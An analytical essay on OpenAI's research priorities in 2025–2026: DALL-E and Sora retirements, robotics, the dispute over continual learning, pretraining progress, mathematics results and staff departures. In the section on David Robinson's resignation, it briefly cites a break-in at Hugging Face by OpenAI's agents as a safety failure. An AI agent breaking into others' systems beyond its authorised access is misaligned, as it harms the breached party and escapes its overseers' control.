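OpenAI told developers on 14 November 2025 that it would retire DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, according to *Deprecations*, its list of models it withdraws. Altman's code red memo can't have caused the decision, because the memo came more than two weeks later. People could still use DALL-E through a special page in ChatGPT until 30 August 2026, Tom's Guide reported in *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images*.

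| | DALL-E 2 and 3 | Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to developers | 14 November 2025 | 24 March 2026 |
| End of access for developers | 12 May 2026 | 24 September 2026 |
| End of access for the public | 30 August 2026 | 26 April 2026 |
| Replacement recommended by OpenAI | GPT Image models | None |

ChatGPT Images 2.0 came out on 21 April 2026, five days before the Sora app closed. Its model, gpt-image-2, plans a picture's composition before drawing it, according to Noqta's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026), so OpenAI had applied the idea behind its reasoning models to images. The company then scheduled every earlier GPT Image model for retirement, the last on 1 December. OpenAI probably would not replace its image models this quickly if it were denying resources to the people who build them. ITdaily's *OpenAI retires AI image model DALL-E* also contrasted this with Sora, and concluded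 that the end of DALL-E was historic but would have little practical effect.

The complaint in the FT is therefore puzzling for images. Images 2.0 appeared 11 weeks after the article, so OpenAI must have been working on it, or on research that led to it, when Criddle's sources spoke to her. Perhaps the complaints came mostly from people working on video. Or another group may have taken over image generation from the people who built DALL-E. Nobody has said publicly how many of them worked on the newer models.

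From the point of view of people who make pictures with ChatGPT, OpenAI absorbed DALL-E and improved on it. A researcher who wanted to develop a different kind of image model might have felt neglected, since OpenAI kept working on image generation but dropped the earlier approach. The change also makes the share of compute used outside language models look smaller, even if image research gets as many chips as before.

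### From video to robots

OpenAI kept Sora's research team when it closed the product. A spokesperson told Axios that the team would work on world simulation "to advance robotics". World simulation uses models that learn to predict how a physical scene changes. A robot with such a model can test a movement, such as pushing a cup, in simulation before trying it for real. The team's leader said the aim was to build systems that learn "to simulate arbitrary environments at high fidelity", according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI Redirects Sora's Video Tech Toward World-Simulation for Robotics*.

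OpenAI's explanation in March was consistent with what it had written when it launched the app, which was one use of a longer research programme. *Sora 2 is here* (2025) said that the team had concentrated on world simulation since the first Sora model in February 2024, and that OpenAI expected world simulation systems to be critical for training AI that deeply understands the physical world.

The decision therefore suggests that OpenAI did not simply choose products over research. The company closed the part of Sora that had customers and kept the research, which had none. In June Altman said the company's robotics team had grown out of the world simulation programme, led by Aditya Ramesh, which had also taken in the Sora researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*. The robotics team was hiring engineers, and Altman hoped everyone would eventually have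 a personal robot, though robots were unlikely to bring in much money soon.

But OpenAI didn't say how much compute the researchers would have. After the closure, The Decoder reported that research on world models would continue on a smaller scale. Paying a team of researchers is much cheaper than giving them the chips to train another model like Sora, so OpenAI could keep the researchers and still cut back their work.

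In November, Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that the company had moved its robotics researchers into the main research organisation under Chen, and staff working on hardware and applications into a division under Brockman. OpenAI said it was trying to speed up its work on robots. It still plans to build a humanoid, which Altman wants to show in public in 2027.

The company said its researchers had assumed at the start of 2026 that the best way to make progress in robotics was to build on models such as Sora, but had since found that general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, could control robots directly. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an Nvidia study in which an agent running Astra succeeded at 74.8% of attempts on a simulated test of handling objects, against 51.0% for specialised robot models. O'Shei doubts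 that such scores will hold up in factories, where a robot can't always wait for an answer from a distant data centre. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI seems to regard robotics as "no longer a special problem".

If Astra really is better at controlling robots, OpenAI had a good reason to change its plan. But robotics has now joined image generation on the main branch. It isn't clear how many of Sora's former researchers were on the team that OpenAI broke up, or whether a separate effort on world simulation continues inside Chen's organisation. The reorganisation also came while OpenAI was under pressure to cut costs before a stock-market listing, so the science may not have been the only reason for it.

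The researchers have shown the public little since March. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes a demonstration that spread widely in September, in which an OpenAI robotics employee had Astra paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap mechanical arm. The demonstration showed what a general model could do, not a world simulator. That November, OpenAI had a booth reserved at CoRL, a leading robotics conference, but Shao found it empty. News about the team has mostly concerned its hiring and reorganisation. The press may have missed a technical paper, and eight months is a short time in research. But without published results, outsiders can't tell whether the work OpenAI kept when it closed Sora ever received enough compute to make progress.

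## Was the bet on language models sound?

OpenAI moved its image and robotics research onto its main models because its leaders expected those models to keep getting better. Jerry Tworek also expects them to improve, but doubts they can become AGI without a new way of learning. Jakub Pachocki thinks OpenAI's present methods already lead to AGI. This disagreement lay behind their stand-off over chips and staff. By December 2026, there was much more evidence on the question than when Tworek left.

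### How new training can erase old skills

Continual learning, which the FT calls continuous learning, is a model's ability to keep learning from new data after training without losing what it had already learned. Large language models don't normally have this ability. Once a lab has trained and released a model, its parameters stay the same until the lab updates or replaces the model.

Further training can damage a neural network's existing skills. The network uses the same parameters for many skills, so an adjustment that corrects one answer can spoil another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen in a model with only two parameters. Suppose the model predicts a café bill by multiplying the number of coffees by one parameter and the number of cakes by the other, then adding the results. Its only training example is a $10 bill for one coffee and one cake. Both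 parameters start at zero, so training raises them equally, to 5 each, and the model gets the bill right.

Then a second bill arrives, for one $3 coffee. The model predicts $5, so training lowers the coffee parameter to 3. It leaves the cake parameter unchanged because the new bill has no cake. The model now gets the new bill right but predicts $8 for the old one. Values of 3 for coffee and 7 for cake would fit both bills, but training on the new bill alone couldn't produce them.

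The usual remedy is to mix old examples with new ones. If training alternates between the two bills, the parameters settle at 3 and 7. This is harder for a large language model because its old examples are an enormous collection of writing, and nobody can list every skill that new training might damage. Other remedies limit how far important parameters can move, or store new knowledge in parameters set aside for it, but these restrictions may also reduce how much the model can learn.

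### Tworek's objection

Tworek's main worry is that models don't have a very good way to update their beliefs and knowledge after a failure. "If they fail, you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly," he told the podcast *Unsupervised Learning*, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*. He wouldn't call a model AGI unless it could work through difficulties and get itself unstuck.

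The Decoder's headline overstates this, because reasoning models do learn from mistakes during training. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, a model tries a mathematics problem eight times. If two attempts reach the right answer, the software makes the steps in those two more likely and the steps in the other six less likely. If all eight fail, they get the same score, even if some were more promising than others, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

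Even this kind of learning usually stops once a model is released. Its work one afternoon can show that a method fails, and it can try the same method again the next day in a new conversation.

Tworek also called AI training a "fundamentally fragile process" and contrasted it with human learning, which he thinks is robust and stabilises itself. He concluded that the field needs new learning algorithms and new architectures. An architecture determines how a model's parameters turn an input into an output, and a learning algorithm determines how those parameters change. Forgetting and fragility are mainly problems with the learning algorithm. Tworek could therefore be right about what is wrong with current models even if a better way of training an ordinary Transformer would fix it.

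### Pachocki's reply

Pachocki appeared on the same podcast in April 2026. When the host mentioned that some people had left OpenAI to work on continual learning, Pachocki said he was "a little bit confused" by the movement. He agreed that continual learning was "really the thing" but said OpenAI was already building it, according to the transcript Chiang published.

His argument depends on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without any change to its parameters. Suppose someone shows a model five invoices with the codes an accountant gave them, then asks for the code for a sixth. A good model can often work out the accountant's rule, even though nobody has trained it on that company's invoices. Pachocki pointed out that the title of OpenAI's GPT-3 paper refers to this ability, calling language models "few-shot learners". He said it had driven the effort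 to make the GPT models larger and was the reason for using reinforcement learning, which teaches them to learn in context more efficiently.

On this view, a model can recover from failure within a single long task. It tries something, records what went wrong and reads the record before trying again. To do this well, it has to judge half-finished work. Pachocki said that even when a year-long problem has a clear final test, it is an open question what to do on the first day. He thought pre-training alone had given models some sense of what a good partial result looks like.

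In the café example, in-context learning would leave both parameters at 5 and add a note to the prompt giving the price of a coffee. A model able to use the note would get the new bill right and still predict $10 for the old one, so it would forget nothing. Without the note, it would go back to predicting $5 for a coffee.

A product can save such notes and add them to later conversations, but they take up space and compute, and the software has to find the right one each time. Changing the model's parameters avoids that search and can improve how the model handles tasks that nobody wrote a note about. It is also riskier, because engineers can't easily remove a bad lesson from billions of parameters the way they can delete a bad note, and safety tests done before release may not apply to a model that has changed since.

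The scientific question is how much a model can learn from notes. A page of notes can hold a company's invoice codes, but it is much less clear that notes of any length could replace what a mathematician gains from ten years in a new field. Pachocki might answer that a stronger model needs fewer notes because it can work out more from each one.

He said OpenAI had "made the most progress on this problem so far" by scaling up pre-training and reinforcement learning, but he didn't say it had solved the problem, and he expected more ideas and further steps. OpenAI could therefore start updating parameters after release and describe that as part of the same programme. He and Tworek want much the same thing, but disagree about how far OpenAI has to depart from its present methods to get it.

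### The research intern

OpenAI said on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, the first stage of its plan for an automated researcher. It based this claim on "our measurements" but did not specify what result would count as meeting the goal. The announcement described several changes in how the company's researchers worked.

The best-known figure is that, by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as an agent-workday. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than people's total working time. A researcher could reach 3.1 in a day by running four agents for a little over six hours each, even if the agents produced nothing useful. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents,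 not how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI also had an AI system judge whether agents had fulfilled researchers' requests, leaving out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's definition of an intern includes tasks that take a few days.

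Those interventions are relevant to Tworek's complaint. In some, a researcher probably saw that the agent was stuck and told it what to try. Others may have been clarifications that a human assistant would have needed too. If OpenAI published separate monthly counts of the two kinds, outsiders could see whether agents were getting better at recovering by themselves.

The intern is good evidence that language models can do useful research work. It is weaker evidence that they can find the next method, because high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and people at OpenAI still decide which ideas to pursue.

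### The proofs of autumn 2026

OpenAI's results in mathematics are harder to dismiss. An unreleased model answered questions that specialists had been unable to answer for decades, including one about multiplying matrices (grids of numbers).

The usual way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices (grids of numbers) takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about *n* to the power 2.81, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many expected the true limit to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) traces OpenAI's results over two months. OpenAI reported an exponent below 2.258 in late September and reached 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. Several mathematicians then proved the October result in their own ways. On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can do better,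 and said it had formalised the result in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

Ignoring constant factors, *n*³ is a trillion for grids with 10,000 rows and columns, while the 2024 exponent gives about 3 billion and the new one gives 1 billion. The theorem won't make today's chips faster, because it describes what happens as the grids become extremely large.

The same week brought results on what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls "the two big open problems in optimization". One concerned linear programming, which finds the best plan under given limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of lorries. OpenAI's model found an efficient algorithm for it whose number of steps doesn't grow with the number of digits in the data. The other was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, about shapes with flat faces in any number of dimensions. It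 held that any two corners are joined by a fairly short path along the edges, with a length bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of faces and dimensions. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, places the disproof among major AI results "in all areas of mathematics".

A language-model lab that can produce these proofs has not reached a dead end. The proofs also count against a strong reading of Tworek's remark, since a model that became hopeless at the first failure would be unlikely to finish a long and unfamiliar argument. The matrix proof relies on companion papers from the same collection. If OpenAI gave the model its own earlier results to work from, the model was doing the kind of in-context learning Pachocki described.

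But the proofs don't test continual learning very well. The Chinese news site ifeng reported that OpenAI's collection held 730 manuscripts in 375 series, and that the model had received about 4,000 research questions. If each series answers roughly one question, the model produced a result worth including for fewer than one in ten. The selected results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute each, so the typical success doesn't seem to have come from months of failure and recovery. Tworek's objection is about whether failing at the remaining questions would leave the model any better prepared for its next attempt.

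Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning unusually well. Pachocki told the podcast that OpenAI had used mathematics as a guide for years because it is easy to tell whether a model has solved a problem, and the problems can be as hard as anyone likes. He expects similar progress in fields where success is harder to judge. He also said that a model meant to cure cancer would at some point have to run experiments and learn from the results. That is closer to what Tworek wants, and we can't judge from a proof how well a model would learn from experiments.

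### OpenAI's pretraining record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki (2026) argued that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to predict a very large collection of data. The post included figures, of a kind labs usually keep secret, showing how good OpenAI's models had become at prediction before any later training.

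*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure, log-perplexity, with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives a probability that the next word is "chocolate". The score for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the model's overall score is the average over all the words or pieces of words in the test. A probability of 40% scores 0.92 and a probability of 47% scores 0.76, so lower is better. For its test, OpenAI used some of its own code that it had kept out of the training data.

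The table gives OpenAI's figures as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each score back into a typical probability for the correct next piece of text.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
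| Range in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the 13 models in OpenAI's chart for METR. Tom Cunningham, the economist who had left OpenAI the year before, was a co-author. The paper found that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, the score would take a little over five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.69.

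This is the best evidence for Pachocki's side, because pre-training is the oldest part of OpenAI's approach and the part many people had expected to stop producing gains first. It also fits Mark Chen's statement in December 2025 that OpenAI had spent six months strengthening its pre-training, since the curve began to fall steeply two months later.

Evidence from the years before that supports Tworek more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, and Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of the improvement to reasoning and other training after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining score but scored 127 and 149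 on an index of capabilities, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Tworek's team worked on o3. When pre-training had stalled, OpenAI kept advancing because a few researchers had developed another way for models to learn, and Tworek now says the field needs a new one again. Their work shows that improving the established method wasn't always enough. But it was still work on language models, and Pachocki had backed it, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI should have moved away from them.

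Outsiders also disagree about why the score fell so quickly in 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. In this account, once OpenAI fixed the problem, those improvements arrived together in the model code-named Spud, which Greg Brockman described as the product of two years of research. OpenAI could then quickly train larger models on chips it already had. If gw is right, the steep part of the curve is partly catching up, and it may not last. The episode would also be a good example of patient research on language models that paid off late.

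Raschka would like to see the same chart with computing power in place of dates. OpenAI's supply of chips was also growing quickly, and a chart of scores over time can't separate the effect of more chips from that of better ideas. Toby Ord, whom Mowshowitz quotes, worried that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but points out that there was little test data and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces.

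A sevenfold acceleration in prediction also doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are becoming useful seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a similar falling curve for Anthropic's models and called this measure of prediction an excellent research tool, but noted that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. Broader capability indexes show no matching acceleration in 2026. METR's hypothesis for this gap is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

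The score also doesn't measure what Tworek cares about most, which is whether a model can learn from its mistakes after training. OpenAI fixes a model's parameters before testing its predictions, so a model could reach 0.69 without having this ability.

### Core Automation and the other route

OpenAI's successes show what language models could do, but not what the projects it turned down would have produced, because OpenAI never ran those projects with the same chips and staff.

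OpenAI also doesn't publish the architectures of its models, so outsiders can't tell whether the gains of 2026 came from an ordinary Transformer with better data and more compute or from changes that Tworek would recognise as a new design. In the second case, part of the credit given to the established approach would belong to his.

The closest thing to a test of Tworek's view is his own company, Core Automation, which is working on learning algorithms that go beyond pre-training and reinforcement learning, and on architectures that scale better than the Transformer. Tworek wants models that need 100 times less data and can learn continuously from experience, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. The long-term plans, which reflect his ambition more than the science, include self-replicating factories and terraforming planets.

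The company reportedly sought between $500 million and $1 billion. A filing with US regulators in August put the target at up to $500 million, and Axios reported that Tworek had hired significant talent from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs. Experienced researchers left two of the strongest labs to join him, so his doubts reflect more than a lost argument at OpenAI. But people join start-ups for money and independence as well as for scientific reasons.

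A competitor, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million from investors including Google's venture fund, GV. It estimates that people learn with 100,000 to a million times less data than current models. The company may replace gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters used in the café example. Its investors think these ideas are worth trying, but they need not think the ideas will probably work, because a fund can make money if one such bet in ten succeeds.

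OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026, so Core Automation's $500 million target would cover less than six days of it. If Tworek's company fails, his ideas may have been wrong, or he may have run out of money before testing them on a large model. Success would be much easier to interpret, because a small company would have done something that richer labs could not.

Core Automation also depends on the approach it hopes to replace. The Decoder reported that the company aims to build "the most automated AI lab in the world", with small teams working alongside capable AI agents. The agents available in 2026 are built on language models. If they help Tworek find a better architecture, OpenAI's investment in language models will have funded some of the tools used to make its own models obsolete.

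Tworek has also said that deep-learning research "is done". Taken literally, that looks wrong after a year in which OpenAI's pre-training improved faster than it had since at least 2022. He may have meant that current methods need engineering more than discovery. The comment by gw partly supports that view, since gw attributes the jump to fixing a failed process and collecting existing improvements.

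Some evidence from outside both companies favours caution about new architectures. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published method for building and training a model, and one public collection of training text, from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on different combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made training about 12 times more compute-efficient, while better models and training methods together had made it only 3.7 times more efficient.

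If that pattern holds at large scale, a lab with limited compute might do better to improve its data than to redesign its models. However, the study covered changes the field had published and adopted, mostly adjustments to a familiar design, so it can't measure the value of a design that nobody has managed to scale up. The benchmarks also tested what finished models knew, not whether they could keep learning.

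### Results that would favour each side

A fair test would compare two models that used the same amount of compute and performed equally well at the start. One would keep its parameters fixed and save notes about its work, while the other would update its parameters as it worked. Both would spend several months on something missing from their training data, such as a new programming language or a private company's software. Testers would measure how well each had learned it and repeat old tests to see what each had forgotten.

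Tworek's case would be much stronger if the second model learned more, forgot little and increased its lead as the models grew. If Core Automation showed that its models needed a hundredth of the usual data at several increasing sizes, that would support his argument for new designs even before anyone had solved continual learning.

Pachocki would have the better case if the model with fixed parameters kept up, or if OpenAI built an automated researcher by March 2028 that could spend weeks on a failed experiment, work out what was wrong and use the lesson in its next project without retraining. If people had to step in less often, that would be an early sign of such a researcher, as long as the tasks hadn't become easier.

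The two methods can work together. A model might keep notes during the day and train on the useful ones overnight, with enough old examples to prevent forgetting. Pachocki could call that a further step along OpenAI's path, and Tworek could say that models had needed to update their parameters all along. To find out which part mattered more, a lab could switch off the overnight training and see how much worse the model became.

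## Did the shift to ChatGPT cause the departures?

Tworek and Pachocki disagreed about which research would lead to AGI. The FT, in the version The Irish Times carried, gave a broader reason for Tworek's exit. It listed him with Vallone and Cunningham among those who left "over the strategic shift" from long-term research to ChatGPT, but only Tworek's case closely matches that description.

| Person | Own stated reason | Reason from unnamed sources | Timing relative to the code red of 1 December 2025 |
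|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Cunningham | Tension between serious research and advocacy for OpenAI | OpenAI had become "guarded" about negative findings | Left at least two months before |
| Andrea Vallone | No complaint; wanted to continue her research at Anthropic | An "impossible" job protecting users attached to ChatGPT | Told colleagues at least a month before |
| Jerry Tworek | Wanted to do research that is "hard to do at OpenAI" | Leaders refused him computing power and staff | Announced it five weeks after |

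Even Tworek's case does not clearly show that the shift to ChatGPT caused a departure, because Pachocki may have turned him down on scientific grounds alone. There is no report that Cunningham or Vallone asked for compute and didn't get it.

### One cause or three

The best argument for a shared cause is that pressure on a company to earn more can make several kinds of research harder at once. An exploratory project uses chips that could instead improve the next model. A study of job losses may upset customers and politicians, and a chatbot that discourages attachment may lose some of its daily users. If this argument is right, the three researchers faced the same pressure in different jobs, which would explain why their complaints differed.

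The departure dates fit this explanation better than they fit the code red. Fidji Simo joined OpenAI in 2025 to run its applications business, and from August the chief financial officer reported to her instead of to Altman, according to 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026). The article also cites a report in The Information that some employees thought her arrival had moved power from the research teams to the product teams. Cunningham left the month after the reporting line changed, Vallone gave notice in October, and Tworek resigned in January.

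Something similar happened at Google DeepMind. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the lab reorganised around Gemini and delayed some sensitive papers by six months. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 expected a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". So commercial pressure can lead to complaints about both research freedom and publishing in the same lab. This fits Tworek's view that all the large labs face similar pressures.

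The argument against a shared cause is that commercial pressure could explain almost any grievance at a commercial company. If Cunningham had complained about long hours and Vallone about a bad manager, a reporter could have blamed the race with Google for those too. That the explanation fits three cases, chosen after the people had left, is therefore weak evidence for it.

The pressure had also existed for years, so it can't easily explain why these three people left within five months of one another. Jan Leike complained about "shiny products" in May 2024, and an earlier report on OpenAI's loss of technical staff, excerpted by OODA Loop, quotes a former employee as saying, "People who like to do research are being forced to do product."

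The shift to ChatGPT caused these departures only if it affected the decisions to leave. Tworek might have stayed if OpenAI had given him the chips and staff he wanted. Cunningham's problem could have arisen at any company whose economists reported to its head of global affairs, whatever its chatbot strategy. Vallone's task would have been difficult anywhere, and she chose to continue it at another company with a popular chatbot. Commercial pressure was plausibly part of the background to all three departures, but the public evidence makes it a likely reason only for Tworek's.

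### How often people leave OpenAI

Three departures mean more at a company that people rarely leave. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used public LinkedIn profiles from 2023 and 2024 to estimate how many of each company's recruits were still there after two years. Nolan reported newer figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that compares how many people join and leave.

| Company | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire) | People joining for each one who left (Zeki) |
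|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

OpenAI is well behind Anthropic on both measures. But Zeki's ratio makes fast-growing companies look better, because it rises with hiring even if just as many people leave. Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction. OpenAI's research and engineering staff grew by about 97% a year, with 5.7 people hired for each one who left. At those rates, about 21 people leave during a year for every 100 on staff at the start. The same calculation gives about seven for Anthropic, which grew by 152% a year. Both results are approximate because the growth rates seem to be averages since 2022.

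SignalFire's figure for OpenAI leads to a similar answer, since keeping 67% of recruits for two years means losing about 18% a year. At that rate, about 90 of the roughly 500 people Chen counts as core research staff would leave each year, and nearly 40 would have left between the start of September 2025 and the end of January 2026. Criddle could probably have found three people with serious complaints among that many departures in any year, and Cunningham and Vallone may not have belonged to the core group.

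Neither set of figures shows whether departures rose after OpenAI changed its priorities. SignalFire's data end before the period the FT described, and Zeki gives only one figure for all of 2025. Zeki also leaves out managers and executives, so its count probably excludes Tworek and perhaps Vallone. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautions that OpenAI and Anthropic are too small and young for anyone to judge their retention well.

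A June report from SignalFire (2026) didn't update the retention figures for each lab. It reported attrition of about 9% among engineers at 12 large technology companies, half the annual rate implied for OpenAI. But the 9% figure covers all engineers, including people who have been in the same job for a decade, while the OpenAI figure is based on recent recruits, who are usually more likely to leave.

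A low average can also hide a crisis in one team. After the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, 702 employees signed a letter supporting him. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* (2024) found that only 41 of them, about 6%, had left by the following September. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the 30 or so people who worked on long-term safety had gone by then. At a rate of 6%, that group would have lost about two people. The people who signed were probably happier with Altman than those who refused, but that can hardly explain so large a gap, so something had gone wrong for the safety researchers in particular.

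### Money, chips and the people who came back

OpenAI was also gaining researchers. On 14 January 2026, nine days after Tworek announced his resignation, Simo said that Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz were returning to OpenAI. They had left to help start Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Lia Guy, another researcher at Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly also joined OpenAI.

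*Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) quotes a former OpenAI researcher who said that these moves had "more to do with money than otherwise" and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". The start-up also had fewer chips than the big labs, and unclear product plans had frustrated some of its staff.

These returns show that OpenAI could still attract strong researchers, but they don't contradict the FT. Metz and Schoenholz were going to report to Zoph, and Zoph to Simo, so all three returned to OpenAI on the product side rather than in Chen's research organisation. Kahn and Goldman thought the three might want to build products, or that Simo might have seen a chance to disrupt a rival's fundraising. OpenAI could have become a better employer for people who wanted to work on products while becoming a worse one for others.

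Vallone announced her move to Anthropic the day after Simo's post. Brandom (2026), in *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster*, cited both events as signs that AI labs can't keep their staff. But other researchers were leaving rival labs for OpenAI. Zeki counted 14% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 as going to OpenAI, though 25% went to Anthropic. Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead Gemini, moved to OpenAI in June.

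High pay can keep people in a job or allow them to leave it. Nolan (*OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, 2025) reported that some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year. OpenAI had reportedly offered bonuses of more than $2 million and equity increases of $20 million or more to stop people joining Ilya Sutskever's start-up. But employees who can sell their shares may no longer need the salary. Two former employees told Forlini (*Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*, 2026) that many people, including some outside leadership, had made around $10 million from OpenAI's share buyouts.

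Investors have also made it easier for well-known researchers to leave. David Silver, who led important work on reinforcement learning at DeepMind, raised $1.1 billion for a new company in its first funding round. Tworek could reasonably expect investors to listen to him, so he may have resigned over a refusal he might have accepted a few years earlier. In that case, the refusal and the available funding would both be causes of his departure. However, OpenAI's chips were a reason to stay, because his own company would have far fewer.

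Money is a less likely explanation for Cunningham's move to METR, since it is a nonprofit and has no shares to offer. Vallone may have had a financial reason to move to Anthropic, because it was already discussing a stock-market listing, but OpenAI was too.

### The departures after February

A few of the later departures also fit the explanation that OpenAI was driving researchers out by concentrating on ChatGPT, but most of the best-known ones don't.

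| Type | Person | Month in 2026 | Stated reason or circumstances | Fit with the FT's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Zoë Hitzig | February | Objected to the advertising strategy | Partial |
| Research | Kevin Weil | April | OpenAI was splitting up his science group | Good |
| Safety | Johannes Heidecke | July | No reason reported; left during a reorganisation | Unclear |
| Safety | David Robinson | October | Thought OpenAI released products with too little care | Partial |
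| Commercial | Barret Zoph | June | No reason reported | Poor |
| Commercial | Fidji Simo | July | Health | Poor |
| Commercial | Brad Lightcap | August | Wanted to "start something new" | Poor |

Kevin Weil's exit fits this explanation most closely. He wrote that he was leaving "as OpenAI for Science is being decentralized into other research teams", according to WIRED's *OpenAI Executive Kevin Weil Is Leaving the Company*. OpenAI was also closing Prism, a workspace for scientists that it had launched only in January, and moving its team of about ten people to Codex. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop* linked this to a plan to combine several apps into one. But the scientific work was supposed to continue in other teams, and Weil, a former chief product officer, was not a typical example of a neglected researcher.

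智东西 sees the same pattern in the exit of Joanne Jang, who ran OpenAI Labs. Her group explored new ways for people to interact with AI, and its hardware work was among the side projects Simo wanted to cut back. The outlet interprets Jang's exit as the commercial strategy pushing aside a representative of OpenAI's research culture, but it doesn't quote her giving this reason.

The outlet counted at least 11 senior departures between April and mid-July and argues that they resulted from an earlier decision to focus on revenue. That decision does not explain all of them. Simo, who had led the cuts, left because of her health, and three managers of OpenAI's data-centre programme went to Meta after OpenAI slowed construction of its own sites.

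Hitzig, a researcher, resigned eight days after the FT article and explained why in The New York Times. She had "deep reservations" about advertising in ChatGPT and its potential to manipulate users, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Her objection suggests that commercial pressure troubled people who studied the product's effects, but it wasn't about compute. The head of Anthropic's safeguards research resigned the same week, writing that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions". Two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI also left that week, so OpenAI was not unusual in losing senior people.

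Robinson's complaint is the most detailed from the safety staff. Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 launches, argued in The Atlantic that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

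Chen claims that releasing models to the public makes OpenAI's science better. Robinson also thinks the company learns from deployment, but he thinks the mistakes it learns from have become too dangerous. But he was objecting to the pace of releases in general, and one of his main examples, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, had little to do with improving a chatbot.

Robinson also wrote that three and a half years had made him one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees. That mostly reflects the company's growth rather than departures. If a workforce doubles every year, people who joined at least three and a half years ago make up at most about 9% of it, even if none of them has left.

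Other safety leaders gave different reasons or none. Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, left in July after almost nine years and said he wanted to work on AI safety outside the leading AI companies. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left the same month, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left without an announcement after less than a year. The departure of several safety leaders in one summer would be worth investigating even if they shared no complaint, because OpenAI was reorganising its safety teams at the time.

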